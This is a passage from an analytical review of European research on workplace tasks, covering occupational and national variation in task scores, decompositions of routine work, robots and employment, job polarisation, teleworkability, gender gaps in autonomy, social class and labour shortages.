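| Standardisation | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Teamwork | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| ICT use | 49.8% | 2.4% |

The results support the part of the argument about occupations. Jobs explain roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in most kinds of task content, with dexterity and some kinds of problem solving as exceptions, and 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in methods. Fernández-Macías and colleagues attribute the gap to bargaining. Workers with scarce skills may be able to negotiate more autonomy, but even they would struggle to change how much physical effort a job takes.

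The scores give less support to the claim about countries. Country explains less than 7 per cent of the variation in every index, and no more for methods than for content. Most of the variation in methods is between people in the same job. This may be due to differences between workplaces, personal circumstances or careless answers, and the surveys cannot separate these causes.

Country explains 3.5 per cent of the variation in autonomy between individual workers, so a worker's country is a poor guide to that worker's autonomy. National averages can still differ noticeably, because their spread is nearly a fifth as wide as the spread of individual answers (the square root of 0.035 is about 0.19). These differences can matter a good deal when researchers compare whole countries.

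### Observed and predicted national scores

Sostero used the 2022 module to ask how far differences between national averages come from different mixes of occupations. Sweden might use more digital devices than Romania simply because it has more programmers. The calculation compares two numbers for each country c:

Observed score: O_c = Σ w_co · x_co

Predicted score: P_c = Σ w_co · x_o

The sum runs over all occupations o. The weight w_co is the share of the country's workers in occupation o, and x_co is their average score. The prediction replaces x_co with x_o, the average score for that occupation across all countries, with each country counting equally. The prediction is therefore the score a country would have if its clerks, nurses and cleaners all worked like the European average for their occupation. Sostero made this calculation for 24 countries, leaving out Bulgaria, Malta and Slovenia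 because they do not report occupations in enough detail.

An invented example with two countries and two occupations shows the difference between the two numbers.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks: share of workers | 50% | 25% |
| Clerks: digital score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cleaners: share of workers | 50% | 75% |
| Cleaners: digital score | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Observed score | 0.50 | 0.15 |
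| Predicted score | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The average digital score is 0.7 for clerks and 0.1 for cleaners, which gives the predictions in the last row. The predicted gap between the countries is 0.15, but the observed gap is 0.35. The extra 0.20 arises because both occupations use digital devices more in country A.

Sostero fitted a straight line to the observed and predicted scores of 24 countries. The slope, β, is how many points the observed score rises for each one-point rise in the predicted score. In the example, it would be 2.3. If the occupational mix explained everything, β would be 1. R² is the share of the differences between countries that the line accounts for. The last column adds an approximate 95 per cent range for the slope, calculated from β, R² and the number of countries.

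| Index | Slope (β) | R² | Approximate range of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.80 | 17% | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| Cognitive | 1.78 | 17% | 0.0 to 3.5 |
| Communication | 1.89 | 7% | −1.2 to 4.9 |
| Digital tools | 1.68 | 67% | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Autonomy | 2.93 | 18% | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| Routine | 2.62 | 18% | 0.1 to 5.1 |

Sostero concludes that countries differ more than their mix of occupations would predict on every index except the manual one. The slopes for autonomy and routine are the steepest, as one would expect if methods depend on national institutions. But the uncertainty ranges are very wide, and only the slope for digital tools is clearly above 1.

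The low R² values are better evidence that tasks depend on more than occupation. The mix of occupations accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between countries on five of the six indices. This is partly to be expected for routine, because occupations differ so little on it that a different mix can hardly change a country's average. It is more surprising for cognitive tasks and communication, which are part of the content of work and should follow occupation. The mix of occupations accounts for no more of the differences in these tasks than in autonomy.

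The use of digital tools varies strongly by occupation, but it also varies by country within the same occupation. Software developers make up 5.1 per cent of workers in Sweden and 1.2 per cent in Romania, so a prediction based on each country's mix of occupations correctly puts Sweden ahead. But 60 per cent of nurses in Sweden use digital devices for at least half their working time, compared with 12 per cent in Romania. Sostero argues that this difference depends less on nurses' abilities than on whether their employers have built the devices into the work.

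Methods can differ widely within one occupation, such as general office clerks. Around 40 per cent of clerks in Luxembourg say they have a high level of control over the content of their tasks, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in Greece. *AI, skills, and the labour market* (Sostero, 2025) reports a similar contrast in control over the order of tasks, with 55 per cent of Swedish clerks and 4.2 per cent of Greek clerks reporting high autonomy.

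### Different work or different answers?

Sostero speculates that industrial relations, work cultures and management styles explain the national differences in autonomy and routine, but this cannot be tested with the module's data. People in different countries may instead answer the same question differently. Whether someone has "large" or "some" autonomy is a matter of judgement, and a clerk who expects little freedom may answer "large" where another with the same freedom would answer "some". When comparing occupations, Sostero notes that the routine questions are subjective, and this is at least as much of a problem when comparing countries.

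Some of the scores are hard to believe as descriptions of work alone. The average autonomy score for all workers in Cyprus, including managers, is 0.098. That is slightly lower than the 0.102 for manufacturing labourers, who have the lowest autonomy of any occupation in the EU.

The content scores have similar oddities. About 61 per cent of Austrian office clerks say they spend at least half their time reading work-related manuals and technical documents, compared with 3.6 per cent of Finnish clerks. Differences in work could hardly produce such a gap in an ordinary office job, so the clerks probably understood the question differently. Translation may be one cause but cannot be the only one. Austria scores 0.42 for communication and Germany 0.12, although most workers in both countries could answer in German. (Germany's low response rate also makes its scores less reliable.)

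The question about digital devices leaves less room for interpretation, because people can estimate their screen time more easily than how free they are at work. The gap in tool use between Swedish and Romanian nurses is therefore more convincing than the gap in work methods between clerks in Luxembourg and Greece, even though methods are central to the argument. Better evidence on methods would need questions about specific practices, such as who draws up the rota or whether software sets the next task.

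### Can American scores describe European jobs?

Many studies apply O*NET's American scores to European employment. In Sostero's formula, this replaces x_o with an American score and keeps the European weights w_co. These studies assume that Greek and Swedish clerks both work like American clerks, so the results for Greece and Sweden can differ only if the two countries employ different mixes of occupations.

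Sostero questions the assumption that occupations vary little between countries. The results suggest that the size of the error it causes depends on the index. The assumption is fairly safe for clerks' physical work, since hard physical work is rare among clerks in nearly every country. For digital tools, a method that relies on it would rank countries roughly correctly but understate the gaps between them. For autonomy and routine, it would miss most of the reported differences, whether these come from the work itself or from how people answered. The test compares European countries only with one another, so it does not show how much any of them differs from the United States.

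When Bisello and colleagues replaced the American data in the 2016 database with Italian data, the largest jobs kept their order on each index, but the distances between them changed. The test was not strict, because the other sources stayed partly the same. Still, it suggests that researchers can use foreign scores to judge whether teachers have more autonomy than sales workers, but should be much more careful about using them to estimate how much autonomy Greek teachers have.

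## Did computers and robots reduce routine work in Europe?

The average amount of routine in an economy can change because the mix of jobs changes or because the jobs themselves change. Suppose a bank closes its typing pool and hires more financial advisers. The average job at the bank becomes less routine, although the advisers work just as they did before. If the bank later makes the advisers follow a script, the average job becomes more routine, although nobody has changed jobs. Both kinds of change happened in Western Europe between 1995 and 2015, and they had opposite effects on the average.

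### Separating the two kinds of change

Researchers separate them with a calculation called a decomposition, or shift-share analysis:

ΔT = Σ Δs_j · mean(T_j) + Σ mean(s_j) · ΔT_j

T is the economy's average routine score, s_j is the share of workers in job j, and T_j is that job's routine score. Δ means the change between two dates, and "mean" is the average of a value at those dates. The first sum is the change between jobs, which comes from people moving into more or less routine jobs. The second is the change within jobs, which comes from the jobs themselves becoming more or less routine.

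In an invented economy with only two jobs, clerks' share of employment falls from 50 to 40 per cent and professionals' share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Both jobs become more routine.

| | Clerks | Professionals | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of employment | 50% to 40% | 50% to 60% | |
| Routine score | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Change between jobs | −0.10 × 0.725 = −0.0725 | 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 | −0.0375 |
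| Change within jobs | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 | +0.0775 |

The two effects add up to +0.04, so work became more routine even though the more routine job lost a fifth of its workers. A researcher who had only the first date's scores and applied them to both dates would calculate that average routine had fallen from 0.50 to 0.46.

The split between changes within jobs and changes between jobs depends on how finely the researcher defines a job. If "clerks" includes both typists and call-centre staff, replacing typists with call-centre staff counts as a change within the job, but with a more detailed list of occupations it would count as a change between jobs.

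### What workers reported

Autor, Levy and Murnane's theory implies that computers should reduce routine work both by reducing the number of people employers need in routine jobs and by taking over routine tasks from those who remain. Bisello, Peruffo and colleagues (2019) tested this for the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. They combined workers' answers to the European Working Conditions Survey in 1995 and 2015 with figures from the European Jobs Monitor, Eurofound's record of employment by job. The same four researchers, who included Fernández-Macías, later published the analysis in a journal as *Routinization of work processes, de-routinization of job structures* (Fernández-Macías, Bisello and colleagues, 2023).

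They measured the total change as the difference between workers' average answers in the two years. To find the part due to movement between jobs, they gave each job a fixed score and changed only the number of people in it. The rest was the change within jobs. Fernández-Macías and colleagues reprint the main results in their 2025 report, *Work in the Digital Era*.

| Index | 1995 | 2015 | Total change | Between jobs | Within jobs |
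|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | 0.410 | 0.433 | +0.023 | −0.016 | +0.039 |
| Standardisation | 0.540 | 0.586 | +0.047 | −0.010 | +0.057 |
| Computer use | 0.270 | 0.444 | +0.174 | +0.024 | +0.149 |

Employment moved away from routine jobs, as the theory predicts. But work within jobs became more routine, and this increase was larger than the decrease from the shift in employment: more than twice as large for repetitiveness and nearly six times as large for standardisation. The increase in standardisation, 0.057, is about a third of the standard deviation between jobs in the 2021 database, which is noticeable but too small to make professionals' work as standardised as assembly workers'.

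The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the fixed job scores come from a different dataset than workers' own answers and start from different levels. For 1995, the job scores give an average of 0.409 for computer use, while workers' answers give 0.270. The figures for change within jobs are therefore differences between two measures that do not quite match. An earlier calculation by Bisello and Fernández-Macías also put the total increase in standardisation at 5.8 points on a scale of 100, compared with 4.7 here. The direction of the changes is more certain. In the earlier calculation, employment moved away from routine jobs in all 15 countries, while workers in most of them reported more routine.

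Social tasks followed the opposite pattern. Bisello, Peruffo and colleagues found that jobs with a lot of social content grew faster than others, but that people in those jobs and others did fewer social tasks than before. This would happen if, for example, a bank hired more advisers but each adviser spent more of the day filling in forms. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the growth of service jobs that Europeans spend more of their working time dealing with people.

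### Which occupations became more routine?

*What do Europeans do at work?* (Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2016) has a more detailed version of the calculation for 2000 to 2010. It keeps each occupation's scores at their 2000 level and applies the 2010 employment shares. The fixed scores and the workers' answers come from the same survey, which avoids the mismatch. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

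| Index | Total change | Between occupations | Within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | −0.021 | −0.007 | −0.014 |
| Gathering and evaluating information | −0.006 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Creativity and resolution | +0.002 | +0.007 | −0.005 |
| Autonomy | −0.011 | +0.009 | −0.020 |
| Repetitiveness | +0.018 | −0.009 | +0.027 |
| Standardisation | +0.077 | −0.016 | +0.093 |
| Machines | −0.013 | −0.023 | +0.010 |
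| ICT | +0.127 | +0.004 | +0.123 |

The total changes in the two problem-solving indices are too small to distinguish from chance, and the change in autonomy is only marginally significant. Employment moved towards occupations with more autonomy, but people reported having slightly less of it. The autonomy score fell by 10 per cent for doctors, 9 per cent for corporate managers and 8 per cent for engineers.

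Routine increased most in occupations where economists had not expected to find it. Standardisation rose for managers, professionals, clerks, sales workers and metal workers. Repetitiveness rose by 33 per cent for teachers, 21 per cent for salespeople and 13 per cent for office clerks. Growing economies were adding jobs in the same occupations where work was becoming more regulated.

The timing gives some support to the idea that computers contributed to the rise in standardisation. If the two sets of figures are comparable, standardisation fell from 0.54 in 1995 to 0.50 in 2000, rose to 0.58 by 2010 and hardly changed after that. Computer use changed little until 2000, rose from 0.29 to 0.42 by 2010 and grew more slowly after that. Both rose in the same decade, but four survey years are far too few to establish a cause.

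### How a computer can make work more routine

In their 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues summarise more than seven years of JRC research on digital technology. They distinguish automation, digitisation and platformisation. In automation, machines replace human labour in some tasks. In digitisation, employers use sensors and other devices to turn parts of the work into digital information and back again. In platformisation, digital networks coordinate work with algorithms, as when an app assigns a courier the next delivery. One warehouse can have all three, with robots that carry the shelves, scanners that record every item and software that assigns each worker the next item to pick.

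The distinction helps to explain how computers can remove routine tasks and still leave work more routine. A clerk can make sense of a paper invoice set out in almost any way. An accounting program needs a supplier code, a date in the right format and a category from a list. It then automates the adding and filing that clerks used to do. But everyone who handles an invoice now has to fill in the same fields in the same order, including engineers who once left invoices to a clerk. Managers usually set the format and can check the data on a central server.

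Fernández-Macías and colleagues call digitisation the most consequential of the three processes. But they also report that in Spanish workplaces that introduced 3D printing and networks of connected sensors, routine fell and workers reported more autonomy, especially in white-collar jobs. They argue that workers use digital devices as tools while managers use them as a source of information, and that the outcome depends on which use dominates. They expect managerial control to dominate in the long run, because new systems can tighten control without making production rigid. The Spanish cases are a reason to treat that forecast with caution.

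The decomposition cannot identify the cause. In the 2016 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues say they cannot know from their data whether computers made occupations more routine. Bisello and Fernández-Macías mention other possible causes, such as subcontracting, global supply chains and the spread of performance targets and quality management, including in the public sector. A hospital that introduces treatment targets might standardise its nurses' work using only paper forms. Workers may also have become more willing to describe their work as subject to targets. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces that adopted computers at different times.

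### What robots did to employment

Industrial robots do some of the most repetitive factory work, such as welding, moulding and handling parts, so they are obvious candidates for replacing routine labour. The number in the EU roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2016, but Fernández-Macías and colleagues show in their 2025 report that a few industries had most of them. Half were in the car industry, and makers of cars, metal products, and rubber and plastics together had 73 per cent. German car manufacturers alone had 27 per cent, though they employed less than 1 per cent of the EU's workers. Because robots were concentrated in so few industries, they could not have changed the average European job very much, even if they had a large effect on jobs such as welding.

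A JRC study by David Klenert and colleagues compared industries from 1995 to 2017 and found a small positive association between robot use and total employment. It found no evidence that robots reduced the share of low-skilled workers. The robots may not have caused the higher employment, since a thriving industry can afford more robots and also hires more people.

José-Ignacio Antón and colleagues compared regions instead. They calculated each region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1995 and the later spread of robots in each industry. A region that had many car workers in 1995 counts as highly exposed, even if its own factories later closed. This reduces the problem, because later changes in local employment cannot affect the 1995 mix. The association between exposure and employment was small and negative for 1995 to 2005, then positive for 2005 to 2015 in most versions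 of the calculation. They found no sign that robots polarised employment. If anything, middle-wage jobs gained slightly more, although that result depended heavily on the method.

These findings contrast with a 2020 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that robots had replaced workers in American industry. Fernández-Macías and colleagues are sceptical of such claims, but they do not say that robots create jobs. Their evidence is strong enough to rule out large job losses in Europe up to the mid-2010s, but not to settle whether the small effect was positive or negative. The gain in productivity is clearer. Between 1993 and 2015, an increase of one standard deviation in robots relative to other non-ICT capital was associated with 3.3 per cent higher labour productivity.

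None of these studies measured routine directly, but case studies by the JRC and the International Labour Organisation come closer. Researchers visited car, clothing and footwear factories in Germany, Spain, Romania, Mexico and Indonesia between 2021 and 2023. Employers had moved workers from automated processes to other positions rather than dismissing them, although the researchers thought job losses could follow in the medium or long term. Heavy and repetitive tasks became rarer, which made the work safer and led some car plants to recruit more women for the line. The remaining tasks were often more standardised and needed less specialised skill, and digital tools monitored the workers more closely. In terms of the taxonomy, repetitiveness and autonomy fell while standardisation rose, so a single routine score might have shown no change.

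Robots are still very rare in services, where most Europeans work. In Italian case studies of logistics, cleaning and health care, automation rearranged tasks without displacing workers. Professional cleaners who received a robot had more to do, because they had to watch and maintain it on top of their usual cleaning. Eurofound reported from its latest European survey of working conditions that technology is more likely to create new tasks for workers than to remove existing ones.

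### Did the middle of the labour market shrink?

Movement between jobs was the smaller part of the change in routine, but most of the economic debate has been about it. If computers replace people in routine jobs, and those jobs are in the middle of the wage scale, employment should polarise.

Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons made the strongest case that computers and robots reduced routine work in Europe. In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), they ranked broad occupations in 16 western European countries by average wage and tracked their shares of employment from 1993 to 2010. The share of middle-paid occupations fell by about nine percentage points, while the shares of the best-paid and worst-paid occupations rose. They attributed this mainly to machines taking over routine tasks, and less to firms moving work abroad. This view remains common. In *Do Recessions Accelerate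 Routine Biased Technological Change In Western Europe* (2025), Rabensteiner and Guschanski start from the finding that such technology is the main reason routine jobs have declined, and ask whether they decline faster in downturns.

The theory of routine-biased technical change assumes that jobs in the middle of the pay scale are more routine than jobs at either end. Fernández-Macías and Hurley (2017) challenged this assumption in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*. If routine instead declines steadily as skill and pay rise, the loss of routine jobs shrinks the bottom of the scale most, and employment grows faster the better a job is, a pattern called job upgrading. Using their own measures of tasks, they did not find that routine was highest in the middle. They also found that routine did not account for the cases of polarisation they observed in Europe between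 1995 and 2007.

The later task scores partly support them, because repetitiveness is much lower in jobs with more intellectual content. But routine work still rises with income and then falls, peaking in the fourth of Sostero's ten income groups, which is below the middle. The answer depends partly on which component of routine a researcher measures, which is one of Fernández-Macías and Hurley's complaints about the theory.

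Researchers also disagree about whether polarisation was the usual pattern. In their 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues describe a study of eight EU countries from 1997 to 2019, which sorted jobs into five groups by wage. The eight countries upgraded as a whole, as did Germany, Ireland and Sweden individually over the long run. Only France polarised consistently. Outside Europe, a comparison of 17 of the world's largest economies found lasting polarisation only in the United States and South Korea. *Routine-Biased Technological Change Does Not Always Lead to Polarisation*, a study of ten OECD countries from 1995 to 2013, supports the same view.

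These accounts are closer than their labels suggest. In Goos, Manning and Salomons's figures, the best-paid occupations gained about three-fifths of the share that the middle lost. Both sides agree that growth was strongest at the top, but they disagree about whether the bottom grew faster than the middle. The answer can depend on whether a study ranks whole occupations or ranks each occupation separately in each sector, since the two methods place some workers differently. The period and region studied also matter. Sweden upgraded from 1997 to 2019, but a study of 130 European regions found that most Swedish regions polarised between 2002 and 2017 when compared with the average of nine countries.

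A comparison of sectors provides the best argument against a purely technological explanation. In the eight countries, private services added jobs at both ends of the wage scale when the economy was growing. Public services added them mainly at the top, whether or not the economy was growing. Falling computer prices do not explain why governments hire teachers and health workers. A country that expands its public services will tend to upgrade, while one that relies on private services is more likely to polarise, even if both use the same technology.

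Routine jobs declined less widely outside western Europe. The Polish research institute IBS (2017) used American O*NET scores and found that routine cognitive work became rarer in most of the older EU members but more common in most of the newer ones.

Upgrading can leave many workers unemployed if low-paid jobs disappear faster than well-paid ones appear, even though the average job improves. German employment records covering several decades show that people in more routine jobs were less likely to be employed one year and five years later, and that this gap grew over time. Comparing the job structure at two dates misses this because it does not follow individuals.

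### Employment since 2011

For more recent years, researchers know much more about which jobs people hold than about how the work in those jobs has changed. Sostero examined which jobs grew and shrank in the EU between 2011 and 2022 and described the trend as a rise in cognitive and digital work. The task scores come from the single 2022 module, so each job has the same score in every year and the trend can reflect only movement between jobs.

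In the earlier 2016 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues applied fixed task scores to employment in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2014. In all four countries, employment moved towards jobs with more social tasks, reading, writing and ICT use, and away from jobs with more physical work, routine and machine use. This analysis has the same limit, and they warn that fixed scores make sense only if the tasks within each job change little over the period.

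That condition did not hold in their own figures. Movement between jobs accounts for only about a seventh of the increase in computer use from 1995 to 2015, so an analysis with fixed scores would have missed the rest. It would also have found a decrease in routine where workers reported an increase. The rise in digital work since 2011 is thus probably larger than the movement between jobs suggests. Finding out whether routine has risen or fallen since then would require comparing workers' answers again, for example by adding the 2024 working conditions survey to the series.

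### Does standardising work prepare it for automation?

Bisello and Fernández-Macías suggest that standardising work makes it easier to automate. If so, the growth of routine within jobs could bring automation to professional work. In their 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues suggest that human resources, marketing and finance could be next, because firms are digitising them heavily.

European data have not so far confirmed that computers and robots reduced routine work in professional jobs, though the idea is plausible and fits the history of factories and offices. Managers and professionals were among those whose work became more standardised between 2000 and 2010, and well-paid jobs continued to grow the most in the following decade. These findings do not refute the idea, because a machine can take over some of a professional's tasks while the profession expands. Employment figures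 alone could hide this effect, so a test has to count the hours people spend on each task.

A convincing test would follow the same workplaces over time and record when each one standardised a task, when it introduced a machine for it and how many hours people spent on it before and after. If the idea is right, workplaces that standardise a task should later cut those hours more than similar workplaces that do not. The researchers would also have to set a time limit, because without one, any standardised job that people still do could be explained as not yet automated. *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* criticises the economists' theory for predicting that highly routine jobs will be automated without ever determining when.

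That paper also notes that most empirical studies use only a measure of routine and leave out other influences. Costs are one of them, since a firm may standardise a task completely and still find that people do it more cheaply. The test would therefore have to allow for wages and the price of machines. It would also have to allow for managers' reasons for standardising. If a company standardises its payroll because it has already decided to buy payroll software, standardisation will come before automation without causing it. The useful cases are those in which managers standardised for some other reason, such as a new safety law, and cheaper machines arrived later.

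It would count against the idea if employers had still not automated a large group of tasks that they standardised long ago, even though suitable, affordable machines exist. Widespread automation of tasks that nobody had standardised would also count against it, and this is more likely now that software can learn from examples.

The surveys can already provide a weaker check. Occupations where workers reported the largest increases in standardisation by 2010 should show a larger fall in the affected tasks by 2024 than other occupations with similar pay. However, each survey samples different people, and its questions cover targets and quality standards in general rather than particular tasks. Bisello and Fernández-Macías also caution that if the mix of tasks in a job keeps changing, today's mix is a poor basis for predicting which jobs machines will take over. This applies to any forecast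 based on task scores.

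## What else is the classification used to measure?

Researchers at Eurofound and the JRC have also used the taxonomy outside the study of automation, to estimate how many people could work from home, compare women's and men's jobs, test theories of social class and look for the causes of labour shortages. Some of these results require data only on the content of work, while others depend on data about methods and tools.

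### Which jobs can people do from home?

Sostero, Milasi and colleagues (2020), in *Teleworkability and the COVID-19 crisis*, used the three kinds of task content to estimate how many jobs could move out of the workplace during the pandemic. People can work on information from anywhere because computers transmit it without loss. Social tasks such as teaching, selling and coordinating can be done by video, though with some loss of quality. Physical tasks such as lifting a patient or repairing a boiler require someone on the spot. Sostero and colleagues concluded that whether a job is "technically teleworkable" depends on its physical tasks.

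The classification has also been used to measure which occupations can be done by telework, based on seven survey questions about physical tasks. Six come from the Italian ICP and one from the European Working Conditions Survey. They cover manual and finger dexterity, general physical activity, handling objects, inspecting equipment or materials, operating vehicles or machines, and lifting people. An occupation that scored above 40 out of 100 on any of them was classed as not teleworkable. Chemical technicians, for example, were classed as not teleworkable because they scored 54.8 for inspecting and 40.5 for handling objects, although their other four scores in the Italian survey were all below 33.

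Sostero and colleagues classified 798 Italian occupations in this way, combined them into 121 international groups and applied the results to EU employment in 2018. About 37 per cent of employees had jobs they could technically do from home. The share was 74 per cent in the best-paid fifth of jobs and 3 per cent in the worst-paid fifth.

A second index measures how much a job would suffer if done remotely. It is the average of an occupation's two highest scores among five social tasks, such as teaching, selling and caring. Only 13 per cent of employees, such as finance professionals, had teleworkable jobs with limited social interaction. Another 22 per cent, including secondary school teachers, had teleworkable jobs with a lot of social interaction. (The two shares add up to slightly less than 37 per cent because this calculation treats each international group as either wholly teleworkable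 or not at all.) The Joint Research Centre later reported that remote work had reduced satisfaction and motivation most in occupations with a lot of social interaction, which supports the second index.

Sostero and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 40 is arbitrary. A single task can decide whether an occupation counts as teleworkable, and with a cut-off of 55, the chemical technicians would have passed on their Italian scores. Medical specialists count as teleworkable but general practitioners do not, although a general practitioner can advise many patients by telephone. Sostero and colleagues also overrode the results for cashiers, who had reported implausibly little handling of objects, and for childcare workers and teachers' aides.

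Sostero and colleagues compare their method with that of Dingel and Neiman (2020), whose *How many jobs can be done at home?* gave an estimate for the United States soon after the pandemic began. Dingel and Neiman used 15 variables from O*NET and also ruled out an occupation if it failed on some of them. But their list went beyond physical work, and an occupation could be disqualified for working outdoors, dealing directly with the public or using email less than once a month. Sostero and colleagues object that contact with the public affects how well people can work remotely, not whether they can, and that the list has no theory behind it.

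The second objection is fair, but their own index shares some of the problems. They criticise Dingel and Neiman for including several variables on operating machines, since people can control some machines remotely, yet two of their seven questions are about inspecting equipment and operating vehicles or devices. Estimates also vary with the data. An adaptation of Dingel and Neiman's approach to the Italian survey found that 30 per cent of workers had teleworkable jobs. *Germany's Capacities to Work from Home* (2020), which combines survey and administrative data, puts the German share at about 56 per cent, well above the 33 to 44 per cent that Sostero and colleagues found in nearly every EU country.

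### Why so few people worked from home

In 2019, only 11 per cent of EU employees worked from home even some of the time. The gap between the share who could work from home and the share who did was widest for clerks. About 84 per cent of clerks had teleworkable jobs, but only 5 per cent worked from home. Among professionals, 71 per cent had teleworkable jobs and 24 per cent worked from home. Sostero and colleagues attribute the difference to methods of work. Managers and professionals have more autonomy and are monitored less, so employers let them work from home, while secretaries had to come in even though their tasks could be done remotely just as easily.

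The social interaction index also suggests that task content was not the main constraint on telework. Before the pandemic, telework was more common in teleworkable jobs with a lot of social interaction than in those with little, although jobs with little interaction should have been easier to do remotely.

In 2020, Sostero and colleagues assumed that nearly everyone who could telework was doing so in the first lockdowns, and noted that their estimate that 37 per cent could telework was very close to survey findings. In the journal version of the study, Sostero, Milasi and colleagues (2023) report that telework among employees stayed below its potential in 2020, especially in lower-level office jobs and in countries with little experience of it. The match with the surveys was therefore weaker support for the index than it seemed.

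Sostero, Bisello and Fernández-Macías (2024) found in *Telework by region and the impact of COVID-19 pandemic* that the share of all workers who worked from home at least sometimes rose from 14 per cent in 2019 to 24.2 per cent in 2021, then fell to 22.6 per cent in 2022, after governments lifted restrictions. The index also became a better predictor of which regions had more telework. This is what one would expect if the pandemic weakened employers' resistance to telework, so that the content of the work mattered more.

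By the index, 54 per cent of employees in Luxembourg and 27 per cent in Romania had teleworkable jobs. According to Eurofound's *Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden lead the way on working from home*, 41 per cent of employees in Luxembourg worked from home at least sometimes in 2024, compared with 4 per cent in Romania. The index cannot explain the difference in take-up because it gives an occupation the same score in every country. Tools may matter as much as methods, since Romanians use digital devices less than Swedes in the same occupation.

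The index treats each detailed occupation as either teleworkable or not, but most people who telework split their week between home and the workplace. Eurofound's *What does the future of telework look like?* reports a 2024 online survey in which 44 per cent of respondents in teleworkable jobs combined home and workplace, 14 per cent worked only remotely and 41 per cent worked only at the workplace. An estimate of how many hours could be worked remotely would have to score the tasks within each job separately.

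### Do women and men do the same job differently?

About 45 per cent of female employees had teleworkable jobs, compared with 30 per cent of male employees, yet before the pandemic women and men worked from home about equally often. Many women work as clerks, whose employers seldom allowed it. This suggests that women may have less control over their work than expected from the content of their jobs.

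Fana, Villani and Bisello (2023) tested this with French data in *Gender gaps in power and control within jobs*. According to Sostero, they found that women had less autonomy than men and were under more control, even after allowing for the type of task. Sostero then looked for the same pattern across the EU in the 2022 job skills module. After adjustment for occupation, women reported about 13 per cent less autonomy than men and, as mentioned earlier, 5 per cent more routine.

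These percentages are relative to men's scores. They amount to roughly 0.05 points on the autonomy index, which is a modest gap, and 0.02 points on the routine index, which is a very small one. The routine gap also seems to come from repetitiveness alone. Before any adjustment, 21 per cent of women and 18.4 per cent of men said their work was repetitive to a very large extent, but almost equal shares of women and men said it involved strict procedures to that extent.

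Both results depend on measuring the methods of work. A database that records only content would show women and men in the same occupation doing similar work, but not who decides how they do it. A database with a single score per occupation would not show the gap between women and men either.

The adjustment is limited because women and men with the same occupational code may hold different positions, and Sostero does not adjust for working hours, seniority or industry. The comparison may also include self-employed people, who are more often men and usually have a lot of autonomy, since Sostero mentions excluding them only from the figures on firm size. It is also unclear how much the content of women's and men's work differs, because Sostero's paper gives two incompatible adjusted figures for manual tasks, with women doing either 20 or 6.8 per cent less than men, and two for cognitive tasks,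 one higher for women and the other lower.

### Do tasks explain social class?

Sociologists usually measure social class by occupation. The standard scheme, known as EGP after Erikson, Goldthorpe and Portocarero, groups occupations by the relationship between employer and worker. In Goldthorpe's theory, employers offer long-term prospects and rewards such as bonuses or shares to people who are hard to monitor and replace, typically managers and professionals. They offer a simpler exchange of pay for work to people who are easy to monitor and replace, such as assembly workers. Clerks and technicians fall in between.

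Gil-Hernández, Vidal and Torrejón Perez (2023) asked in *Technological Change, Tasks and Class Inequality in Europe* whether tasks explain class better than employment relations do. They used answers from more than 68,000 employees in the 2005, 2010 and 2015 rounds of the European Working Conditions Survey. They took 11 indices from the taxonomy, covering content, methods and tools. They measured employment relations with two indices, one for types of reward and one for time horizons, meaning how secure workers felt and whether they expected to advance.

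One study calculated how well employment relations predicted a worker's class, first without and then with tasks included. Men with time horizons one standard deviation longer were 10.6 percentage points less likely to be in a working-class job rather than a managerial or professional one. With tasks held constant, the difference was only 3.2 points, so tasks accounted for about 70 per cent of the link. The average across the study's comparisons was 66 per cent.

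Tasks also accounted for 35 to 50 per cent of the pay gap between managers or professionals and most other groups, more than employment relations did. For women in intermediate jobs, however, tasks explained only about 10 per cent of the gap. Employment relations better explained who had a permanent contract. Among women, they accounted for over 40 per cent of the class gap in permanent employment, and tasks for less than 20 per cent.

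Computer use and intellectual tasks contributed most to the results on class and pay, while repetitiveness and autonomy contributed less. The taxonomy classes computer use as a tool, so a study of content alone would have left it out. Studying only routine would have missed most of the pattern, partly because standardisation does not follow the class hierarchy. Standardisation is highest among lower supervisors, technicians and skilled manual workers, and lowest among clerks and lower-level sales and service workers.

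The comparison between tasks and employment relations slightly favoured tasks, because eleven task indices have more chances to pick up differences between classes than two fairly crude indices of employment relations. Some of the evidence for tasks could also equally support Goldthorpe's account of why employers offer different contracts, since autonomy is a reasonable sign that a worker is hard to monitor and intellectual tasks are a sign that a worker is hard to replace. Gil-Hernández and colleagues report similar results when they leave autonomy out, which answers only part of this objection.

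They suggest refining the class scheme rather than abandoning it, for instance by adding the average tasks of each occupation. Intellectual work, computer use and autonomy were unequally distributed between the classes, and this changed little from 2005 to 2015, so occupational class still captures much of the inequality that tasks produce.

### Are labour shortages about skills or about bad jobs?

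Employers who cannot fill vacancies often blame a lack of skills, but workers may also avoid jobs that are exhausting or give them no say in how they work. Sostero used the 2022 module to look for signs of either cause. Compared with other occupations, shortage occupations should involve more reading, calculating and computer use if the problem is skills, and harder physical work, more routine and less autonomy if it is working conditions.

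Sostero compared the average scores of occupations that national employment services had reported as in shortage for 2022 with those of all other occupations. About 46 million people worked in the shortage occupations. Sostero gives this as 37 per cent of total employment, but that cannot be the share for the whole EU, because Sostero counts about 190 million people in work there in 2020. Shortage occupations scored about 30 per cent higher on manual work, 10.4 per cent lower on use of digital devices, 3.7 per cent lower on cognitive tasks, and about 2 per cent lower on both autonomy and routine.

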